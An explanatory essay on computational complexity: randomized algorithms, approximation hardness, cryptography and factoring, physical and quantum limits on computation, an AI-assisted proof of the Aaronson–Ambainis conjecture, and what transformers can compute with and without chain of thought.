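Testing whether a number n is prime shows how random choices can help. If n is prime and a is any smaller positive number, a to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when we divide it by n. For n = 9 and a = 2, the power is 256, which leaves 4, so 9 is not prime. In the 1970s Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed a stricter version of this test. If n isn't prime, a trial with a randomly chosen a detects this at least three quarters of the time, so the chance that twenty trials all fail to detect it is less than one in a trillion. Gwern notes that after a few repetitions of such a method, a hardware fault from a cosmic ray is more likely than a wrong answer.

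Randomness has not made any NP-complete problem easy. Hertli's algorithm for 3-SAT makes random choices and still takes exponential time. Most theorists believe that any yes-or-no problem with a fast randomized algorithm also has a fast one without randomness.

### Changing the question, and protein folding

Sometimes people can replace a hard task with an easier one that meets the same need. A warehouse robot may be worse at finding its way than a human worker, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location.

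Protein structure prediction became much easier in a similar way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the classic question is which shape has the lowest energy. In a simplified model, each amino acid either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid without crossing itself. The best fold puts the most water-avoiding pairs side by side, not counting neighbours along the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

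In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its neural network AlphaFold 2 in a blind test on proteins whose structures had not yet been published. Its median error in predicting the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because AlphaFold does not have to handle every possible chain. Evolution has favoured natural proteins that fold quickly and reliably, since a chain that got stuck would usually be useless to the cell. If a chemist built a chain that encoded a hard instance of 3-SAT, the molecule itself would probably fail to reach its lowest-energy shape.

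AlphaFold also uses information that the simplified model leaves out. It was trained on more than 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold doesn't prove that the shape it predicts has the lowest energy, and its predictions are often less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

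### Problems that are hard even to approximate

MAX-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible, where each condition requires at least one of three different variables to have a specified value. If we set every variable by tossing a coin, a condition fails only when all three of its variables have the wrong value. This has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so on average 875 out of 1,000 conditions hold. A program can always do at least this well by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied conditions if the remaining variables are set by coin toss.

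In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, then for any fixed ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy a fraction 7/8 + ε of the conditions, even when some assignment satisfies them all.

Håstad's proof builds on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992. Spot checks are normally a poor way to test a certificate, because an assignment might break only one condition in a million, and checking ten at random would almost certainly miss it. The theorem states that every problem in NP also has certificates in a format that makes errors easy to find. A checker tosses coins to decide which bits of the certificate to read, and it reads the same fixed number however long the certificate is. If the answer to the instance is yes, some certificate always passes, and if the answer is no, every certificate fails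 at least half the time.

We can list every check the coins might select and write each one as a fixed number of 3-SAT conditions. All the conditions can hold together if the answer is yes, but if it is no, at least half of the checks fail, so some fixed fraction of the conditions must fail too. An algorithm that approximated MAX-3-SAT closely enough to tell these two cases apart would solve every problem in NP.

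The travelling salesman problem is even harder to approximate if detours can be shorter than direct trips. Suppose we give every link in a network length 1 and every missing link an enormous length. If an algorithm always came within a fixed factor of the best tour, we could use it to tell whether the network has a tour that uses only its original links, which is an NP-complete problem. These results assume only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them. They are also worst-case results, so a SAT solver may still satisfy every condition of a practical instance.

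### One-way functions

Encryption needs problems that are hard on typical instances. A bank generates its keys at random, so an attacker has to fail on nearly all of them. Cryptographers therefore look for a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x. An attacker who sees only f(x), for a random input x of size n, tries to find any input that gives the same output. The success probability of any polynomial-time attack, even a randomized one, shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k.

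If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist, because anyone can check a proposed input by computing f. But P ≠ NP does not guarantee that they exist, because the hard instances might be extremely rare. Impagliazzo named the possibilities in 1995. In "Heuristica", P ≠ NP but problems in NP are easy on average. In "Pessiland", typical instances can be hard, but nobody can generate hard instances together with their solutions, so there are no one-way functions. In "Minicrypt", one-way functions exist, but there is no public-key encryption, which would let anyone encrypt a message using a published key. Nobody has ruled out any of these.

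Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 system, which used subset sum, showed that basing encryption on an NP-complete problem isn't enough either. In a tiny example, the secret list is 2, 3, 7, 14. Each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so it is easy to work out that 23 must be 14 + 7 + 2. To hide the list, the owner multiplies each number by 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 31, which gives the public list 10, 15, 4, 8. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds 10, 4 and 8 and sends 22. The owner multiplies 22 by 25, which undoes the multiplication by 5, and the remainder after division by 31 is 23.

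In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack. Subset sum is still NP-complete in general, but the disguised lists were special instances that turned out to be easy.

### Factoring and RSA

RSA, a widely used encryption system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each public key contains the product of two large secret primes, usually 617 digits long. Anyone who can find the primes can read messages encrypted with that key.

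Factoring is probably not NP-complete. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, considers the yes-or-no problem "does N have a prime factor smaller than k?" The complete list of N's prime factors is a certificate for either answer. Theorists doubt that any NP-complete problem has short certificates for its "no" answers, so a fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP. Recht adds that problems with certificates for both answers usually turn out to be in P. He knows of only three with no known fast algorithm, including factoring. The evidence that factoring is hard therefore comes mostly from decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm.

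The best published methods for factoring a number N look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For example, when N is 1649, 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Euclid's algorithm then finds that the greatest common divisor of 1649 and 114 − 80 = 34 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

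The fastest known version for large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. This grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, but more slowly than an exponential. In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored a 270-digit challenge number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). By the formula, a 617-digit number would need about 35 billion times as much computation.

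The formula has long depended on unproven assumptions about how often suitable remainders occur. In November, Google Research published six AI-generated papers on these assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who says the papers prove the sieve's running time without the assumptions but do not speed it up. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) ("Scientist almost certain that AI labs are holding back findings") instead describes a new algorithm, but also says it has no practical use for breaking encryption.

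### The rumour of November 2026

In late November an unconfirmed rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic suspected of breaking RSA"), it grew out of a blog comment by Aaronson, who later crossed the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. On 30 November, Aaronson explained in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the breakthrough he had definite information about concerned a different kind of encryption and needed a quantum computer. Neither company has announced a fast factoring method, and on 3 December Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) ("Rumours of a key AI advance in cryptography") still reported no concrete evidence.

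Even a polynomial-time method might not threaten RSA. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* ("Has AI really broken RSA?") gives the example of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps on a number with n binary digits. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years to run it on a standard key, which has 2,048 binary digits.

The result Anthropic did publish, on 30 November, concerns lattice problems. In a typical one, an attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, where each equation has a small error, and has to find the numbers. Without the errors, subtracting multiples of one equation from another would solve the problem quickly. Lattices appeal to cryptographers because in 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random instances of one lattice problem are at least as hard as the worst instances of another. Nobody has shown that the other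 problem is NP-hard, so even this kind of encryption relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Anthropic's algorithm attacks structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern keeps keys short. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use these lattices. A panel of 21 cryptographers examined the work, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the actual standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured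 lattices, while three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

Attackers can also replace the problem with one that doesn't require factoring. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The methods include hiding bugging devices in computers intercepted in the mail, stealing private keys and tapping the links between data centres.

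## How much would faster machines and quantum computers buy?

A machine a million times faster can handle inputs a million times larger if the algorithm takes n steps, but only about 20 more variables if it takes 2ⁿ. Physics also limits how fast any machine can run and how little energy it can use. Quantum computers avoid such steep growth in the number of steps for a few problems with the right mathematical structure, including factoring. For a search with no structure, they reduce the number of steps only to about its square root.

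### A millionfold speed-up

A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes about 8.6 × 10¹³ steps in a day. This table shows the largest input it can handle in that time, and the largest for a machine a million times faster:

| Steps needed | Billion steps a second | A million times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 86 trillion | 86 million trillion | × 1,000,000 |
| n² | 9.3 million | 9.3 billion | × 1,000 |
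| n³ | 44,000 | 4.4 million | × 100 |
| 1.308ⁿ (Hertli's 3-SAT algorithm) | 119 | 170 | + 51 |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 | + 20 |

In the last two rows, the speed-up adds to the input size instead of multiplying it. If 2ᵐ = 10⁶ × 2ⁿ, then m = n + log₂ 10⁶, which is about n + 20.

A better algorithm can help much more than a faster machine. For 3-SAT with 100 variables, trying every assignment would take the faster machine 40 million years, while Hertli's algorithm would take the slower one 8 minutes.

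*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years, and a search that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle two more variables each year. Much of this growth comes from higher spending. The computation that a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so a millionfold increase on a fixed budget would take 34 years.

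### Chaos and the weather

The same logarithm limits how far ahead we can predict a chaotic system, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 10 and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.271828…, the next values are 0.71828… and 0.1828…. If we know only six digits of the starting number, we know nothing about the value after six steps. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely gives six more digits, which lets us predict only six more steps.

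Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ / Cε).

Here ε is the error in the first measurement, δ is the largest error we can accept, and C is a constant that depends on the system. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which small errors grow, and the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). Dividing ε by a million adds about 14 Lyapunov times (ln 10⁶) to the forecast.

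In weather forecasts, errors in the position of large storms double roughly every two days. If all errors grew at that rate, measurements a million times more accurate would extend forecasts by 20 doublings, or about 40 days. The real gain would be much smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied this effect in 1969. In a simple model of turbulence like his, each halving of the smallest distance observers can resolve extends the forecast by only about 63% as much as the previous halving did. However many times they halve it, the total gain stays below about 2.7 times the first gain, because 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … adds up to about 2.7. Most estimates put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

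A faster computer can't replace missing weather measurements, but it can run the forecast many times from slightly different starting points, which shows how likely rain is. Averages can also remain predictable much further ahead than the weather on individual days. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

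### Limits on energy and speed

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. A bit of unknown value can be in two states, and erasing it leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings have to make up for this loss of possible states by absorbing heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

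The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for about 4 × 10⁵⁴, or 2¹⁸¹, bit erasures. If testing one assignment erases at least one bit, a year of the Sun's output could power a brute-force search over at most 181 variables. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, the same energy would be enough for only seven more variables.

Current chips are far from Landauer's limit. An AI chip that uses 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2024, uses about 170 million times kT ln 2 per operation. Each operation erases many bits. If we guess a thousand, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum per bit. Eliminating that waste would let a 2ⁿ search handle only about 17 more variables with the same energy.

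In 1962 Hans Bremermann derived a limit on speed by combining E = mc² with the uncertainty principle, which makes it harder to tell energy levels apart in a short time. He concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. That is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, made a similar calculation in 2000 using a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from its previous one, so it can take at most 4E/h steps a second. If a one-kilogram computer could use all of its mass as energy, the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. With a volume of one litre, such a computer would have a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. If the AI chip weighs about a kilogram, it performs roughly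 10³⁵ times fewer operations a second than Lloyd's limit allows.

The next table shows how many variables a brute-force search could cover if each assignment took only one step or one erased bit.

| Computer | Steps | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip, for a year | 6 × 10²² | 75 |
| The Sun's output for a year, at Landauer's limit | 4 × 10⁵⁴ | 181 |
| One kilogram for a year, at Lloyd's limit | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
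| The Earth's mass for the age of the Earth, at Bremermann's limit | 10⁹² | 305 |
| The visible universe since the Big Bang, by Lloyd's estimate | 10¹²⁰ | 398 |

These limits are a serious obstacle to brute force, but not necessarily to a method that uses an instance's structure, as SAT solvers do.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. An AND gate does this, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate instead has three inputs, a, b and c, and three outputs. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if both are 1, so if c starts at 0, the third output is "a and b". The gate erases nothing, because applying it again restores the original inputs.

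In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to make any computation reversible:

1. Run the program and keep a record of every step.
2. Copy the answer.
3. Run the program backwards, which clears the record without erasing it.

Reversible computing takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory, but in principle it has no minimum energy per step. In practice the machine has to run slowly, because circuits lose more energy when they switch quickly, and correcting errors requires some erasure, which uses energy. Engineers have built only small reversible test circuits. Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits still apply to reversible computers, because they are limits on speed.

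### What a quantum computer does

A quantum computer's basic operations are reversible too, until someone measures the result. Its unit of memory is the qubit, which has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Because amplitudes can be negative, they can cancel each other.

A common operation, the Hadamard gate, changes the amplitudes (α, β) to

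((α + β)/√2, (α − β)/√2).

A qubit that is certainly 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). One Hadamard gate changes them to (1/√2, 1/√2). Measuring the qubit then would give 0 or 1 with equal probability, but applying a second Hadamard gate instead restores (1, 0), because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +½ and −½. This cancellation, called interference, makes the result certain again, which a second coin toss cannot do.

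Suppose f is an unknown rule that assigns a bit to 0 and a bit to 1. Between the two gates, we apply f once by reversing the sign of the amplitude for x whenever f(x) = 1. If f(0) = f(1), the final measurement gives 0. If they differ, the amplitudes just before the second gate are (1/√2, −1/√2) or (−1/√2, 1/√2), and the measurement gives 1. So we learn whether the two values are equal from one query, where an ordinary computer needs two, but we don't learn what either value is.

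The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A quantum computer can apply a test to every assignment of a 3-SAT instance in one operation, but a measurement then gives only one assignment, at random, which is no better than guessing. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and for most problems nobody knows how to do this efficiently.

### Shor's algorithm

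In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do it for factoring. His algorithm uses the fact that the remainders of successive powers repeat. When we divide 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 by 21, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the pattern starts again. The period is 6, so 21 divides 2⁶ − 1, which equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Euclid's algorithm then finds the greatest common divisor of 21 and each of these two numbers, which gives the factors 7 and 3. If the powers of one number don't lead to factors, we can try the powers of another.

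For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can also have hundreds of digits, and no known method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can compute the remainders for a huge range of exponents together and then apply a quantum version of the Fourier transform. The amplitudes cancel except near frequencies that match the period, so a measurement gives one of those frequencies. Ordinary arithmetic then recovers the period from it.

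The number of steps Shor's quantum algorithm needs to factor a number grows at most roughly as the cube of the number's length in binary digits. For a standard 2,048-bit RSA key, that is about 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁵ for the number field sieve, the best published classical method, ignoring constants in both cases. People usually call this gain exponential, although the number of steps the sieve needs grows somewhat more slowly than exponentially. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor just as quickly as quantum ones.

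### Grover's algorithm and why it can't be improved

In 1996 Lov Grover, an Indian-American computer scientist, found a quantum algorithm for searching N items when the only way to find the right one is to test them. It works with four items as follows:

1. Give all four the amplitude ½.
2. Test them together, which reverses the sign of the right one: ½, ½, −½, ½.
3. Replace each amplitude by twice the average minus itself. The average is ¼, so the new amplitudes are 0, 0, 1, 0.

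After one test, a measurement gives the right item with certainty. For larger N, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the right item's amplitude, so the algorithm needs about 0.8 × √N rounds.

For 100 variables, Grover's algorithm needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials. If each round took a tenth of a millisecond, the search would last about 2,800 years, far longer than Hertli's algorithm needs on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could speed up Hertli's algorithm in a similar way, but the running time would still grow exponentially, at about 1.144ⁿ. Adding machines also helps less than it does with ordinary computers, because splitting the list among a million quantum computers makes the search only a thousand times faster.

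Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm for this kind of search can improve on √N queries by more than a constant factor. Their proof starts with an algorithm that makes T queries to a list with no right item. If we make item x the right one, each query changes the machine's state by at most twice the amplitude on x. The algorithm can detect the change only if these amplitudes add up to at least some constant c over all T queries. This must hold for every x, so the total over all N items is at least cN. But the squares of the amplitudes in one query add up to at most 1, so the amplitudes add up to at most √N. The total over T queries is therefore at most T√N, so T must be at least c√N.

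The proof covers only algorithms that learn about the items by testing them. An algorithm for 3-SAT can also read the conditions, so a fast quantum algorithm for it remains possible.

### BQP and NP

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every instance. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as we like. BQP contains P and a yes-or-no version of factoring. It is inside PSPACE, because an ordinary computer can calculate the probability of a "yes" by adding up the contributions of every possible path one at a time, reusing the same memory. A quantum computer therefore can't solve the halting problem.

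Most experts think that BQP does not contain the NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) that these problems seem to have no fast quantum algorithms, despite decades of effort to find them.

BQP may also contain problems outside NP. In 2009 Aaronson proposed a problem called Forrelation as evidence. An algorithm can query two functions, f and g, and must estimate how closely f matches the Fourier transform of g. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal used a version of Forrelation to prove that, with a suitable oracle, BQP contains problems outside the polynomial hierarchy, a much larger class that includes NP. As with other oracle results, this doesn't settle whether BQP contains such problems without an oracle.

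### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Shor's algorithm works because the remainders are periodic, which almost no random sequence is. Such a restriction on the input is called a promise. The possible gain is much smaller for yes-or-no problems without a promise, where every possible input has a correct answer. Microsoft (2020) describes a proof that if a quantum algorithm needs T queries for such a problem, an ordinary algorithm needs at most about T⁴. The earlier limit, from 1998, was T⁶.

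Many researchers suspected that something similar holds on most inputs even if the quantum algorithm works only on some of them. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis connected this idea to a conjecture about polynomials. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n bits whose value is between 0 and 1 on every input. The influence of bit i is the average of

(p(X) − p(Xⁱ))²

over all inputs X, where Xⁱ is X with bit i flipped. If V is the variance of p, the conjecture is that some bit has influence at least (V/d)ᶜ, for a fixed constant c.

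The degree matters because a polynomial of high degree can have no variable with much influence. The polynomial for a majority vote is an example, and its degree grows with the number of voters. When 101 people vote at random, each voter changes the result about 8% of the time, and with 10,001 people only 0.8%.

If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of outputting "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the conjecture is true, this takes few queries on most inputs.

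On 6 November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean 2026) shows that c = 7 is enough. The proof assigns a weight to each bit of each input x. For any other input y, the weights of the bits where x and y differ must add up to at least |p(x) − p(y)|. Earlier work had shown that a total weight of about d² is always enough. The main new step shows that when the total weights are small, some bit must be influential. For a function f that outputs 0 or 1, the largest influence is at least 4 × A × B. Here A is the average of 1/(total weight) over all inputs, counting inputs where f = 0 as zero, and B is the same average, counting inputs where f = 1 as zero. If f copies the first bit, a weight of 1 on that bit is enough, so A and B are both ½ and the formula gives 1, which is exactly that bit's influence. To apply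 this to p, the proof uses a function that outputs 1 when p(x) is above some threshold and 0 otherwise.

The ordinary algorithm that follows from this proof makes at most

(4T)⁸ × ε⁻¹⁴ × δ⁻⁸

queries to estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is more than 10³⁴. The result rules out exponential savings in queries on random inputs, but it leaves room for very large polynomial ones.

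It also doesn't affect Shor's algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that most researchers didn't believe in the speed-ups the result excludes. The result applies only to yes-or-no problems. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found a search problem on random data where a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one.

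Turturean used an unreleased Anthropic model, which produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean accepted the proof, but Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) ("A start-up says an unreleased Anthropic AI solved a problem") notes that people still had to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Infobae and Root.cz reported that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct.

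Specialists have since gone through the argument. On 10 November Blanc and colleagues published a version with simpler steps and weaker numbers. The same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a much shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, including a new proof of the one ingredient they needed from Turturean. I think this result is very likely correct. An attempt from 2019 turned out to be wrong and its authors withdrew it, but it had neither a Lean check nor a second proof.

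### Quantum hardware

Qubits are fragile, and today's machines make far too many errors to run Shor's algorithm on a real encryption key. To detect and correct errors, engineers can spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In December 2024 Google reported that the error rate on its 105-qubit Willow chip roughly halved each time the grid of qubits grew, from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 and then to 7-by-7. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that just under a million noisy qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in less than a week. Chip.pl's *Nastała bezwarunkowa supremacja kwantowa. Teksańscy badacze zakończyli wieloletni spór* (2025) ("Unconditional quantum supremacy has arrived. Texan researchers have ended a long dispute") mentions a Harvard system with 3,000 qubits.

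Some claims that a quantum computer has outperformed ordinary ones have failed because someone found a better classical method. In 2019 Google said its Sycamore processor took under four minutes to do a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. According to Chip.pl, a laboratory in Shanghai later did the task in 14 seconds on a conventional supercomputer.

Two experiments from 2025 avoid this problem by relying on proved lower bounds. In one, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used 12 qubits for a task that provably requires at least 62 bits of ordinary memory. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025) describes the other, in which a team led by Daniel Lidar ran a version of Simon's problem on IBM's 127-qubit processors. The task is to find a hidden pattern in a function by querying it. The team found that the quantum advantage grew exponentially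 with the size of the problem. The task has no obvious practical use, because the experimenters had to hide the pattern themselves.

Better algorithms also reduce the hardware a quantum computer needs. In October 2026, according to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed quantum circuits that beat the best published ones, in some cases using a tenth of the resources or less.

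## What can machines that learn compute, and what can they learn?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do a limited amount of computation before each word they write, however hard the question is. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely which problems such a model could solve if it answers at once, and which it could solve if it writes out its reasoning first. They know much less about what a model can learn from data. A 2024 theorem that seemed to show no machine could learn human-like behaviour in a reasonable time depends on a doubtful assumption.

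### The work behind each token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model first computes a weighted average, for each position, of information from that position and earlier ones. This step is called attention. The model then applies a fixed calculation to each position's list separately. After the last layer, it uses the final position's list to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

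Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A longer text gives attention more positions to average, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, but not with the difficulty of the question. Suppose two 3-SAT instances have the same length, but one is trivial and the other is extremely hard. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately does the same number of multiplications for both.

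A transformer that answers at once takes about n² steps on an input of n tokens, because each position attends to at most n positions. Deciding who wins from a chess position on an n-by-n board takes more than polynomial time, so no transformer that answers at once can do it correctly for every position on boards of every size. This limit doesn't rely on any conjecture.

### Fixed depth and the class TC⁰

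Circuits give a tighter limit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how long the circuit takes when its gates work in parallel. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that stays the same for all input sizes. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all except NOT can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

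*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, if each of its numbers has at most about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is just enough bits to give every position its own number. The proof translates the network into a circuit. The main difficulty is attention, which averages up to n numbers, but majority gates can count and so can compute averages. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and since the number of layers is fixed, so does the whole network.

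A ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. Finding the ball from the list of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. One person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but many helpers could find it faster by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds, so it would fail on a long enough list unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found.

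Most theorists think there is no such shortcut, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question. Merrill and Sabharwal's claims that a transformer cannot solve large systems of linear equations or 3-SAT in one pass therefore depend on unproven assumptions. The 3-SAT claim needs only the assumption that TC⁰ and NP differ, which is weaker than P ≠ NP. Eric Allender proved unconditionally in 1999 that a slightly stricter version of TC⁰ does not contain the permanent.

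What a transformer can compute also depends on its bits of precision. If their number stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class we get by removing majority gates from TC⁰. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute a majority vote. More bits don't help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

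These limits apply only to inputs that are long enough, so a large network might still follow a thousand swaps correctly. The limits arise because a transformer processes all the positions in a text at the same time, which also makes it practical to train, since thousands of chips can share the work. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have a similar weakness.

### Writing out the steps

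A model can do more computation in sequence than its fixed depth allows by writing intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer. It runs all its layers for each new token, which depends on the previous ones. So a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. In the cup puzzle, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, and each position depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

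*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved how much this helps. The last row of the table comes from work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems solvable with about log n memory |
| About n | the cup puzzle and every other problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve in one pass, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
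| Any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | everything a Turing machine can solve |

One half of the result about P is easy. A polynomial number of tokens, each requiring polynomial work, takes polynomial time in total. For the other half, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. The transformer has no tape, so it works out the symbol under the head from earlier tokens:

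1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's square.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step when the head was on that square.
3. It looks up the symbol the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, it looks at the original input.

After five steps, the machine that adds 1 to 1011 has moved right four times and left once, so its head is three squares to the right of where it started, on the last digit. It was last there at step 4, when it wrote a 1. The machine is now in the "carry" state, so the sixth token records that it writes 0 and moves left.

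The proof uses an idealised kind of attention that can pick out one position exactly, and a slightly modified version of a standard component. These assumptions matter less now. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual kind of attention can also imitate any Turing machine, if they can write unlimited tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T reasoning tokens can evaluate any circuit of T gates, even if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits.

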